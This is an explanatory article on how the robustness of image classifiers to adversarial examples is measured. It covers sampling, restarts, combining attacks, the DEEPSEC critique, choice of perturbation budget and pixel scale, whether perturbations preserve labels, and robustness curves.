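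Strong attacks on large models take a lot of compute, so many evaluators use a subset of images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. That sample size is reasonable if the evaluator fixes the list before running any attack, and it gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at worst. Taking the first images in a folder is risky because they may cover few classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so the first 1,000 images in a copy sorted by class would cover just 20 classes.

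Shirian and colleagues document their sample unusually well. They attacked all 10,000 test images in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, in a fixed order. For ImageNet, they used a recorded random seed to pick one validation image from each class and used the same 1,000 images for every model. They report that two standard ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, classified 766 and 800 of those images correctly. They also fixed the smaller samples for follow-up experiments in advance, and checked for missing images and duplicate runs before combining results. Using one image per class gives every class equal weight, but one image is too few to tell which classes are easiest to attack.

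ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 classify different sets of images correctly (766 and 800 images), so their ASRs are measured on different images. A paired comparison of the models should use all 1,000 images and record whether each model still gives the right answer under attack. McNemar's test then works as it does for two attacks.

### Seeds and restarts

Because its starting point is usually random, PGD may fail on an image with one seed and succeed with another. An evaluator who runs it R times on each of n images can summarise the results in two ways. With s = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

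$$\text{average over restarts} = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} s_{ir} \qquad\qquad \text{any restart succeeds} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{r}\, s_{ir}$$

Suppose that, out of 100 images, 30 break on every run, 30 never break, and the other 40 each break with a probability of 0.3 per run. The average success rate is about 42% however many runs the evaluator makes, but the share of images broken at least once is about 63% after five runs and 69% after ten. The average describes what an attacker with a single try can expect. Robust accuracy is about the worst case, so it should be based on the share broken at least once and reported with the number of restarts. The same distinction matters for repeated attempts on chatbots.

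Restarts can change the result a lot. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, Shirian and colleagues raised the ASR of APGD-L1 from 95.58% to 98.08% by going from one run to five, which more than halved the share of surviving images, from 4.4% to 1.9%. On the 700 ImageNet photographs, the uncapped ASR rose from 88.7% after one run to 91.9% after four and 92.4% after five, and was still rising when the runs stopped. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying random starting points at least once, and mention earlier work in which ten or more were effective. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks restart internally, which gives them an unfair advantage over attacks that get a single run.

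The rule for choosing among runs also affects the measured success rate. In the ImageNet experiment, Shirian and colleagues kept the run with the highest loss, which can discard a successful attack. Suppose one run leaves the true label with a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest thinly over many other labels. The model is still right, and the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. Another run leaves the true label with 0.45 and gives a rival label 0.50. The model is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. The published figures may therefore slightly understate how often at least one of the five runs succeeded.

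*ARMOR++* uses three seeds and counts an image as broken if at least two of them succeed. This is a fair way to describe typical performance, but it leaves out images broken by only one seed, which a persistent attacker would also break. The paper correctly avoids treating three runs on 713 images as 2,139 separate trials. Runs on the same image tend to give the same result, so pooling them would shrink the margin of error from 3.7 points to 2.1 without adding any new images. The paper reports the variation between seeds separately.

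All this assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If a defence adds fresh randomness to each prediction, a single success may be luck, so the evaluator should run the model on the altered image several more times before counting the attack on that image as a success.

### Several attacks

An evaluator with several attacks faces much the same choice. If an image counts as broken when any attack breaks it, robust accuracy becomes

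$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where a ranges over the attacks and the bracket is 1 if the model f still gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The minimum sits inside the sum, so each image faces whichever attack works best on it. Moving the minimum outside gives robust accuracy against the best single attack, which can't be lower and is often higher.

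In the earlier example, attack A fools 30 of 100 images, attack B fools 25, and 10 of those images are fooled by both. Averaging the two attacks gives a robust accuracy of 72.5%, the best single attack gives 70%, and the per-image worst case gives 55%. Adding a third attack that never works raises the average to 81.7%, which makes the model appear more robust, but leaves the worst case at 55%.

The gap between the best single attack and the per-image worst case is often much smaller than this. Carlini and colleagues say the two are often very close in practice, but still prefer the per-image figure. It also avoids reports in which one defence does better against one attack and worse against another, leaving no way to rank them. In the ℓ1 study, AutoAttack broke 985 of 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, and APGD-L1 alone broke 962. The ASRs differ by only 2.3 points, but 38 images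 were still correctly classified after the single attack, compared with 15 after the ensemble.

### The DEEPSEC dispute

The best-known argument about averages and denominators in this field began with DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences whose results appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" and also presented the objections as a poster at the same conference.

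DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average performance against all the attacks, which put NAT, a weak form of adversarial training, first on CIFAR-10. Carlini replied that NAT had already been shown to be less accurate than the method of Mądry and colleagues under actual attacks in every norm tested. The average also mixed threat models in a way that matched no real attacker's behaviour. According to Carlini, a robustness score of 60% meant that an attacker who first picked a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then a random attack for that norm would fail 60% of the time.

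DEEPSEC compared attacks using success rates that had different denominators. It created adversarial examples on an undefended model and tested the defended models only on the examples that had fooled the undefended one. One attack, LLC, takes a single step towards the label the model gives the lowest probability, and ILLC is a stronger version that takes many steps. Against one defence, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, which made the weaker attack look more than twice as good. But only 134 of LLC's 1,000 examples had fooled the undefended model, while all 1,000 of ILLC's had. LLC therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

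DEEPSEC also gave no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's implementation of FGSM 16 times and got a mean ASR of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing a new random sample of 1,000 images each time would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so most of the variation must have come from something else. With that much noise, the difference between single runs of two equally variable attacks would have to be about 19 points to be significant at the 5% level. The noise doesn't explain why DEEPSEC's success rate was so low, though. DEEPSEC reported 30.4% for FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.3, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model, almost five standard deviations above the mean of the 16 runs.

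The objections about averages and denominators are the hardest to dispute, because a reader can check them with arithmetic. The claim that DEEPSEC implemented its methods badly needs outside evidence. Besides the FGSM result, Carlini reported that the official version of another attack, JSMA, succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 76% for DEEPSEC's version. DEEPSEC's success rates for PGD and the closely related BIM, 82.4% and 75.6%, contradicted the 100% in earlier work. Carlini also found that DEEPSEC's adversarial training departed from the method of Mądry and colleagues by using a small model, training partly on unaltered images, and stopping after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini still thought the main results could serve as evidence of how well attacks transfer to defended models, since DEEPSEC had created all its adversarial examples on undefended ones.

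## Choosing the perturbation budget

Croce and colleagues, summarising Carlini's critique, list excessively large perturbations among DEEPSEC's faults. An attack succeeds more often when it may change more of the input, so anyone who picks the budget after seeing the results can also pick the success rate. In Inkawhich's notebook, the success rate ranges from 3.1% to 85.8% depending on the budget, ε. Someone promoting a defence could accurately quote only the lowest rate, and someone promoting an attack only the highest.

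A success rate can't be interpreted without the norm, ε and pixel scale. An ε of 0.1 is far stricter in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, it lets each pixel change by a tenth of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but by 25.5 grey levels if they run from 0 to 1.

### Raising ε until the label flips

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into a solid grey square, as Carlini and colleagues point out. The model can give that square only one label, which is wrong for every image of another class. With ten equally common classes, no model can have robust accuracy above 10% at this budget. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image. Raising ε until the label changes is therefore certain to succeed, so the change is not evidence that the model is fragile.

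The same reasoning can be used to spot impossible results. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper for reporting 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, where a grey square should have fooled the classifier most of the time. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read ballots, includes tests at ε = 255/255, the full range from black to white. Robust accuracy should be 0% at that budget because the attacker can replace the image with any other, but one model still classified 16% of images correctly under an iterative attack, which means the attack failed on those images.

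A minimum-norm attack has no budget, so it should succeed on every image, and a 100% success rate does not measure the model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median size of the perturbation instead. An evaluator can also set a threshold and count every larger perturbation as a failed attack, which gives an ordinary success rate at that budget.

An evaluator has to set the perturbation budget before running the attack they will report. They can try several values of ε on images outside the test sample, then write down the norm, ε and scale they chose. Otherwise they could adjust the budget until the result looks good, as they could with the choice of image or target label.

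### Where the customary budgets come from

Most evaluators don't choose ε themselves. They use the number that earlier papers used.

| Data set | Budget (0-to-1 scale) | Source | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.25 | Goodfellow and colleagues | pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues | none for this value |
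| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | none for this value |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Croce and colleagues, from earlier work | the true label should stay the same |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Croce and colleagues, from earlier work | the true label should stay the same |

Only the first of these comes with a specific argument. Goodfellow and colleagues note that MNIST images are essentially black and white, so a classifier ought to cope with values that vary within a range 0.5 wide, or 0.25 in each direction. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 0.3, slightly more than this argument covers. They say that the permitted changes should capture perceptual similarity, but they don't explain why 0.3 does so for digits or 8 for small photographs. (They write the CIFAR-10 budget simply as 8, on a 0-to-255 scale, and the MNIST budget on a 0-to-1 scale, so a reader has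 to notice that the second is almost ten times the first.)

For the other two budgets, Croce and colleagues refer to thresholds "established in the literature" without saying who established them. RobustBench then made these budgets the standard for its public rankings. Using the same few budgets makes more than 120 evaluations much easier to compare than if each paper had chosen its own, but the values may not be right for other images or purposes.

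Goodfellow and colleagues also give a stricter argument for any 8-bit image. The format discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to them. This argument is probably the hardest to dispute, but it supports a budget of only about one grey level, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Some recent papers adjust the budget used in earlier work. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, keeps 8/255 for most data sets because previous work used it, but lowers ε to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue to avoid accidentally changing the true label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for medical images and repeats the experiments at 8/255. The overall pattern of results was the same, which supports the findings better than a citation for either budget would.

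### Pixel scales

Programs store the same picture on different scales, and ε has to change with them.

| Scale of the pixel values | 8/255 written on this scale | Grey levels allowed by ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 25.5 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 12.75 |
| 0 to 1, then normalised with a standard deviation of 0.225 | 0.139 | 5.7 |

The TensorFlow notebook uses a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the usual 0-to-1 scale. Its ε of 0.1 is therefore 0.05 on the usual scale, or 12.75/255, which is about three times the customary ImageNet budget. Its smallest value, 0.01, is about 1.3/255, or a third of that budget. The notebook includes no value between these two.

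Normalisation causes a less visible error. Many classifiers expect the program to subtract an average μ from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation σ. A change of size ε in the original image then becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

For σ = 0.225, a typical value for ImageNet, a budget of 8/255 should become 0.139 after normalisation. If an attack uses ε = 8/255 on the normalised image instead, it changes the original image by at most 0.225 × 8/255, or 1.8/255. The attack then has less than a quarter of its stated budget, so the model looks more robust than it is. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial charts, avoids this by defining ε on the raw 0-to-1 scale and converting it whenever a model takes normalised inputs. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, each needs its own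 converted budget.

The clipping limits need converting as well. With μ = 0.406 and σ = 0.225, black becomes −1.80 and white becomes 2.64. A program that still clips to the range 0 to 1 will raise every black value to the mean, an unintended change of more than 100 grey levels that would make the attack look very powerful.

Making normalisation the first step inside the model is a simple way to avoid both errors. The attack then works on unnormalised pixels, and ε keeps its usual meaning.

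Readers can easily mistake the scale of ε, as in an early example from Goodfellow and colleagues. They report an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, and state in a footnote that they had preprocessed the images to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The budget was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, which doesn't translate directly into grey levels. A reader who missed the footnote could take it for 25.5 grey levels.

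### Checking the finished image

Clipping an image to the valid pixel range can only bring it closer to the original, while rounding to whole grey levels can take it further away. This isn't a problem with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because the original values and the limits are all whole grey levels. But the MNIST budget of 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels, and a change of 76.5 may round to 77, which is over the limit. The evaluator can prevent this by rounding the limit down to 76.

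In ℓ2, many small rounding errors add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and rounding moves each by at most half a grey level. In the worst case, that adds

$$\frac{0.5}{255}\times\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.11$$

to the length of the change, which is over a fifth of the customary budget of 0.5. The usual effect is much smaller, but an attack that stops exactly at the limit may exceed it once someone saves the file.

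The safest check is to load the finished image, subtract the original and measure the difference in the stated norm. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the average measured size of its perturbations in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ alongside the budgets. The maximum is also worth reporting, since an average can hide a few images that exceed the budget.

Even experienced evaluators have missed this kind of error. In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported reducing the robust accuracy of a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" to almost zero. Stanislav Fort, who had helped design the defence, couldn't reproduce the result and examined their code. As Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, the attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round stayed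 within 8/255 of its starting image, but each later round started from the previous round's output. The total change grew to 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. Comparing the final image with the original would have exposed the error by the second round.

The authors confirmed and corrected the bug. In the new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), attacks within 8/255 cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. In Fort's preliminary test, a larger version of the defence kept more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Even after the correction, the defence is much weaker than its designers had reported.

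### Converting between norms

For a change δ to an image with n values, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes limit each other:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$$

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one when every value changes by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, √3072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74. That is about 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For a 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1.

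An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half the range from black to white, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids, so the ℓ∞ budget isn't always more generous. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* lists both as "Medium" budgets. That label is reasonable for a table, but lower accuracy at one of these budgets isn't evidence that the model is weaker in that norm.

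A guarantee in one norm implies a smaller guarantee in the other. A model that resists every ℓ2 change of length 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image also resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. Resistance to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 guarantees resistance only to ℓ2 changes of length up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The implied guarantees are much smaller than the customary budgets, so an evaluator who cares about both norms has to test both.

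By the same conversion, the MNIST ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. The budget is therefore large, on the same scale as the distance between different digits, although a change of 8.4 in an arbitrary direction won't usually produce another digit.

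### Does the true label survive?

Robust accuracy counts a changed prediction as an error, on the assumption that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. If the perturbation turns an image of a 3 into a 5, the model should change its answer, but robust accuracy still counts the new answer as an error.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST by trying to change the digit that people see while staying within the budget. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the closest match, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. The researchers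 counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

At ε = 0.3, the program changed the label of 21% of the digits, and the hand-made changes succeeded 26% of the time. At ε = 0.4, these rates rose to 37% and 88%. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. With 100 images, the 95% interval around the 21% runs from about 14% to 30%, but a better search would probably find more digits whose label can be changed.

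This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that people can easily read digits after changes of 0.25. FGSM adds a pattern chosen to make a model misclassify the digit, whereas Tramèr and colleagues redrew the digit. But a fixed budget allows both kinds of change, so a model has perfect robust accuracy at that budget only if neither changes its prediction.

One defence came with a proof that it kept at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at this budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction says 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its old answer, even on images where that answer had become wrong.

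Robust training can also make this problem worse. Some images altered at ε = 0.3 looked to people like a different class. An undefended model agreed with the new label on 33% of these images, and a model trained with PGD at the same budget agreed on 0%. The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across models trained at a range of budgets. Even models trained with ε below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended models.

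The MNIST results don't carry over directly to photographs, where the usual budgets are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and a change of 16/255 made a cat on ImageNet look like a shower-curtain print. Both are well above the usual budgets.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the customary budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, which left 2,629 altered test images that fooled it. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled all of these images. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. The researchers called an altered image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.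 By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, often because the picture now clearly showed something else.

Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371/9,273).

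The study is good evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes changes an image's correct label, but the exact share is uncertain. The three people who labelled the images were all on the research team, and the images are tiny. Their average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images and still below 90% on the unaltered versions, so some of the "invalid" images were probably hard to label even before the attack. The corrected figure of 79.49% also favours the model, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among those it got wrong. The model would still get credit for keeping the original label on an image that had become something else. AutoAttack also makes different images for each model, so excluding the same 727 images would not make for a fair test of another model.

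Fort saw something similar with properly bounded attacks at 8/255. A lecture audience mostly gave the same labels as the model, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes, so this adds little to the larger study.

A visible change may leave an image's label intact, so an evaluator needs to decide whether the budget should keep changes imperceptible or preserve the label. *SORA* justifies its budgets partly by the convention that adversarial changes should be imperceptible. However, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which includes a survey on how well people detect such changes, uses 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image.

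No norm can determine for every image whether a perturbation changes the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues show that covering the bird in a goldfinch photograph with a pineapple can change the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding random noise that is hard to see. They also prove that finding a distance measure that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a program could label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled image.

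### Do real attackers keep to a norm?

All of this assumes that a small norm is the right limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that for security it usually isn't. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

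The attackers in their examples all have limits, but those limits don't resemble an ε. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to evade copyright detection and keep the match watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a large border. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Norms also match perception poorly, since shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large change under any of the usual norms.

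Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defence at ε = 0.3. They altered only background pixels, by any amount, so that the digit stayed easy to read. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of six tries.

An attacker may not need to alter any images, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that lower clean accuracy make it easier. Mądry and colleagues report 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so the attacker would need about 21 images on average against the first model and about 8 against the second.

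Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. They call norm-bounded attacks "highly limited" and agree that resisting them doesn't imply resisting realistic ones. They defend the norm because it makes the test precise, so others can check a claim and prove it wrong. They also argue that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. Croce and colleagues similarly describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both Gilmer's paper and Carlini's, says in a note to Gilmer's that studying small changes can be useful basic research with later benefits for security.

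The argument that failure on small perturbations carries over to real attacks is strong when the attacker can edit the file directly. The boxing pirate can make large changes, so he can also make small ones. The argument is weaker for the stop sign, because an attacker can't set each pixel that the car's camera will record. It also assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, a model that "fails" may be giving the same label that people would give the perturbed image, so a model doesn't need to be robust at that budget.

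The budget should therefore depend on what the evaluator wants to find out. To compare a new defence with published ones, it is sensible to use the customary budgets, even where no one has justified them, because results at a different ε would not be comparable. For a new kind of image, the evaluator can ask people who weren't involved in the research to label attacked samples at several budgets, and choose a budget at which the labels stay the same. For a product with real attackers, it makes more sense to start from what the attacker has to preserve. A test of a copyright filter might allow any crop, border or recolouring that leaves the match watchable, and report results for small pixel changes separately.

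## One fixed threshold or a whole curve

Testing at a single budget doesn't show how accurate a model is at other budgets. A model with 50% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 might have 48% at 10/255, or only 10%. An evaluator can instead find the smallest change that fools the model on each test image. Sorting these changes by size gives robust accuracy at every budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed the name "robustness curve" for the resulting graph.

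### A curve from ten distances

Suppose an attack finds these smallest successful changes for two models on the same ten images. The size of each change is its ℓ∞ norm in grey levels, so 9 means 9/255.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Model B | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

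Both models get image 4 wrong before any attack, so its distance is 0. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of the N images whose distance d is larger than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

In order, model A's distances are 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 20. Seven of them are above 4, so A's robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 is 70%. Five are above 8, so at 8/255 it is 50%. The median distance is 8/255, halfway between the fifth and sixth. A's curve starts at its clean accuracy of 90% and drops by 10 points at each nonzero distance.

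| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 70% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 50% | 30% |
| Median distance | 8/255 | 7/255 |
| Mean distance | 8.2/255 | 6.9/255 |

B is 20 points ahead of A at 4/255 and 20 points behind at 8/255. The curves meet at 6/255, where both models score 60%, and A leads from 7/255 onwards. Both budgets are valid, but they rank the models in opposite orders.

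### Finding the distances

A minimum-norm attack searches for these distances directly. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes one called FAB. It treats the model as linear around the current image, estimates where the label would change, and moves to the nearest point on that boundary, with a bias towards the original image. Whenever the model mislabels the new image, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. For the four-pixel "cat" classifier, the linear estimate is exact. Dividing the score of 0.5 by the sum of the absolute weights, 8, gives a distance of 0.0625. Since the brightest pixel can rise by only 0.05, the other three have to move further, which increases the distance to 0.067.

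PGD needs a budget, but an evaluator can use it to produce the same curve by binary search. Suppose the evaluator searches whole grey levels up to 32 for image 1 and model A. PGD succeeds at 16, fails at 8, and succeeds at 12, 10 and 9, so the distance is 9. This takes five runs, compared with 32 to try every level. The search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget also succeeds at any larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, because the larger budget permits all the same changes, but a real attack can take different steps at a larger budget and fail. Carlini and colleagues treat a success rate that falls as the budget grows as a sign that the attack is flawed.

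With either method, the curve is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the error can be large. Mądry and colleagues reported a median ℓ2 distance of more than 5 for their MNIST model. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, 2018) measured a median of 1.4 for the same model, using an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels.

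### Where the curve has to end

An unbounded attack should always reach a 100% success rate, so only its distances measure the model's robustness. A lower rate is a sign that the attack is weak. Schott and colleagues record a failed attack as an infinite distance. When they ran a one-step ℓ2 attack on the model of Mądry and colleagues, the median distance was infinite, so the attack found no adversarial example for at least half of the digits. Another attack broke the same model at a median distance of 1.4, so the infinite median shows only that the one-step attack was weak.

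Under an ℓ∞ budget, the curve must fall to chance by ε = 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same grey square. If a published curve is still above chance there, the attack failed on some images.

Some errors are unavoidable at smaller budgets. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance between images of different classes. The closest pair in CIFAR-10 differed by 0.27 in ℓ∞, and they conclude that accuracy and robustness must start to conflict at about that budget. Half of that budget is enough, because an attacker can move either image to the midpoint between them, and no model can label the midpoint correctly for both. At least one error is therefore certain from about 0.135, or 34/255. In a collection of German traffic signs, the closest pair differed by only 0.07,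 so the same argument gives about 9/255. The argument uses only the closest pair in each data set, so it proves very few errors unavoidable, but it shows that a budget can be harmless on one data set and too large on another.

### Do real curves cross?

Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in how they were trained. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy.

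| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training plus a penalty for small margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty for several norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The top three methods at 1/255 are in reverse order at 4/255. By 8/255, adversarial training has gone from first to last, although its one-point gap to the next method is too small to mean much. Curves can provably cross any number of times. Given any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, one can construct a data set and two classifiers so that one classifier wins at every budget on the first list and the other wins at every budget on the second. Of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at a single threshold.

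A threshold can also distort training. Training a model to resist changes of up to ε may push its point of failure only just past ε. This seems to have happened with the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained at 0.3. Schott and colleagues measured its robust accuracy as 88% at 0.3 but its median distance as 0.34, so accuracy fell to 50% within another 0.04. Their own model, Binary ABS, had 77% accuracy at 0.3 and a median distance of 0.44. They call the other model's lead at 0.3 an artefact of the threshold and say that a threshold of 0.35 would strongly favour theirs. The sharp drop is real, but Binary ABS's lead at larger budgets is less useful than it sounds, because an attacker with these budgets can sometimes change the digit that people see, as Tramèr and colleagues showed. Some of the predictions that stay unchanged out to 0.44 are therefore no longer correct.

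*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is the early large study of robustness curves. It tested 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, against 15 attacks. For attacks that need a budget, it used a binary search over budgets on each image. Its main example of curves that cross compares two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. TRADES was more accurate than the method of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Those budgets are about 13 and 38 grey levels, both well above the customary 8.

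Two curves in their results cross at more ordinary budgets. The RSE defence adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions, while Convex trains on a provable bound. Under an iterative attack close to PGD, RSE had the larger median distance (0.018 against 0.016), but Convex had the higher robust accuracy at 8/255 (34.3% against 23.5%). RSE had the higher clean accuracy (86.1% against 66.3%), but Convex was more accurate from a budget somewhere between 5 and 8 grey levels. Such crossings are probably common, because defences often give up clean accuracy to gain robustness.

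Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries an attack uses. They count a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps as more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. This helps estimate how many steps or queries an attacker needs, but both models have a robust accuracy of zero. They advise other researchers to make curves the main way of reporting robustness.

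### Attack frontiers and defence frontiers

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues tried to replace fixed thresholds with whole curves. They measured them for 30 published models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, using 1,000 images per model and norm.

The attack frontier combines the results of seven minimum-norm attacks, which are also run from random starting points and towards particular wrong labels. For each image, it takes the worst case, which is the smallest distance at which any of these attacks fools the model. If one attack succeeds at a distance of 9 and another at 7, the frontier uses 7.

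Running the whole pool on every new model would be slow, so they looked for combinations that need fewer queries but come close to the frontier. Each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one query. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the block of queries that most reduces the gap between the curve and the frontier per query. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and each larger combination contains the smaller ones. They chose the combinations on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, where the combinations came almost as close to the frontier.

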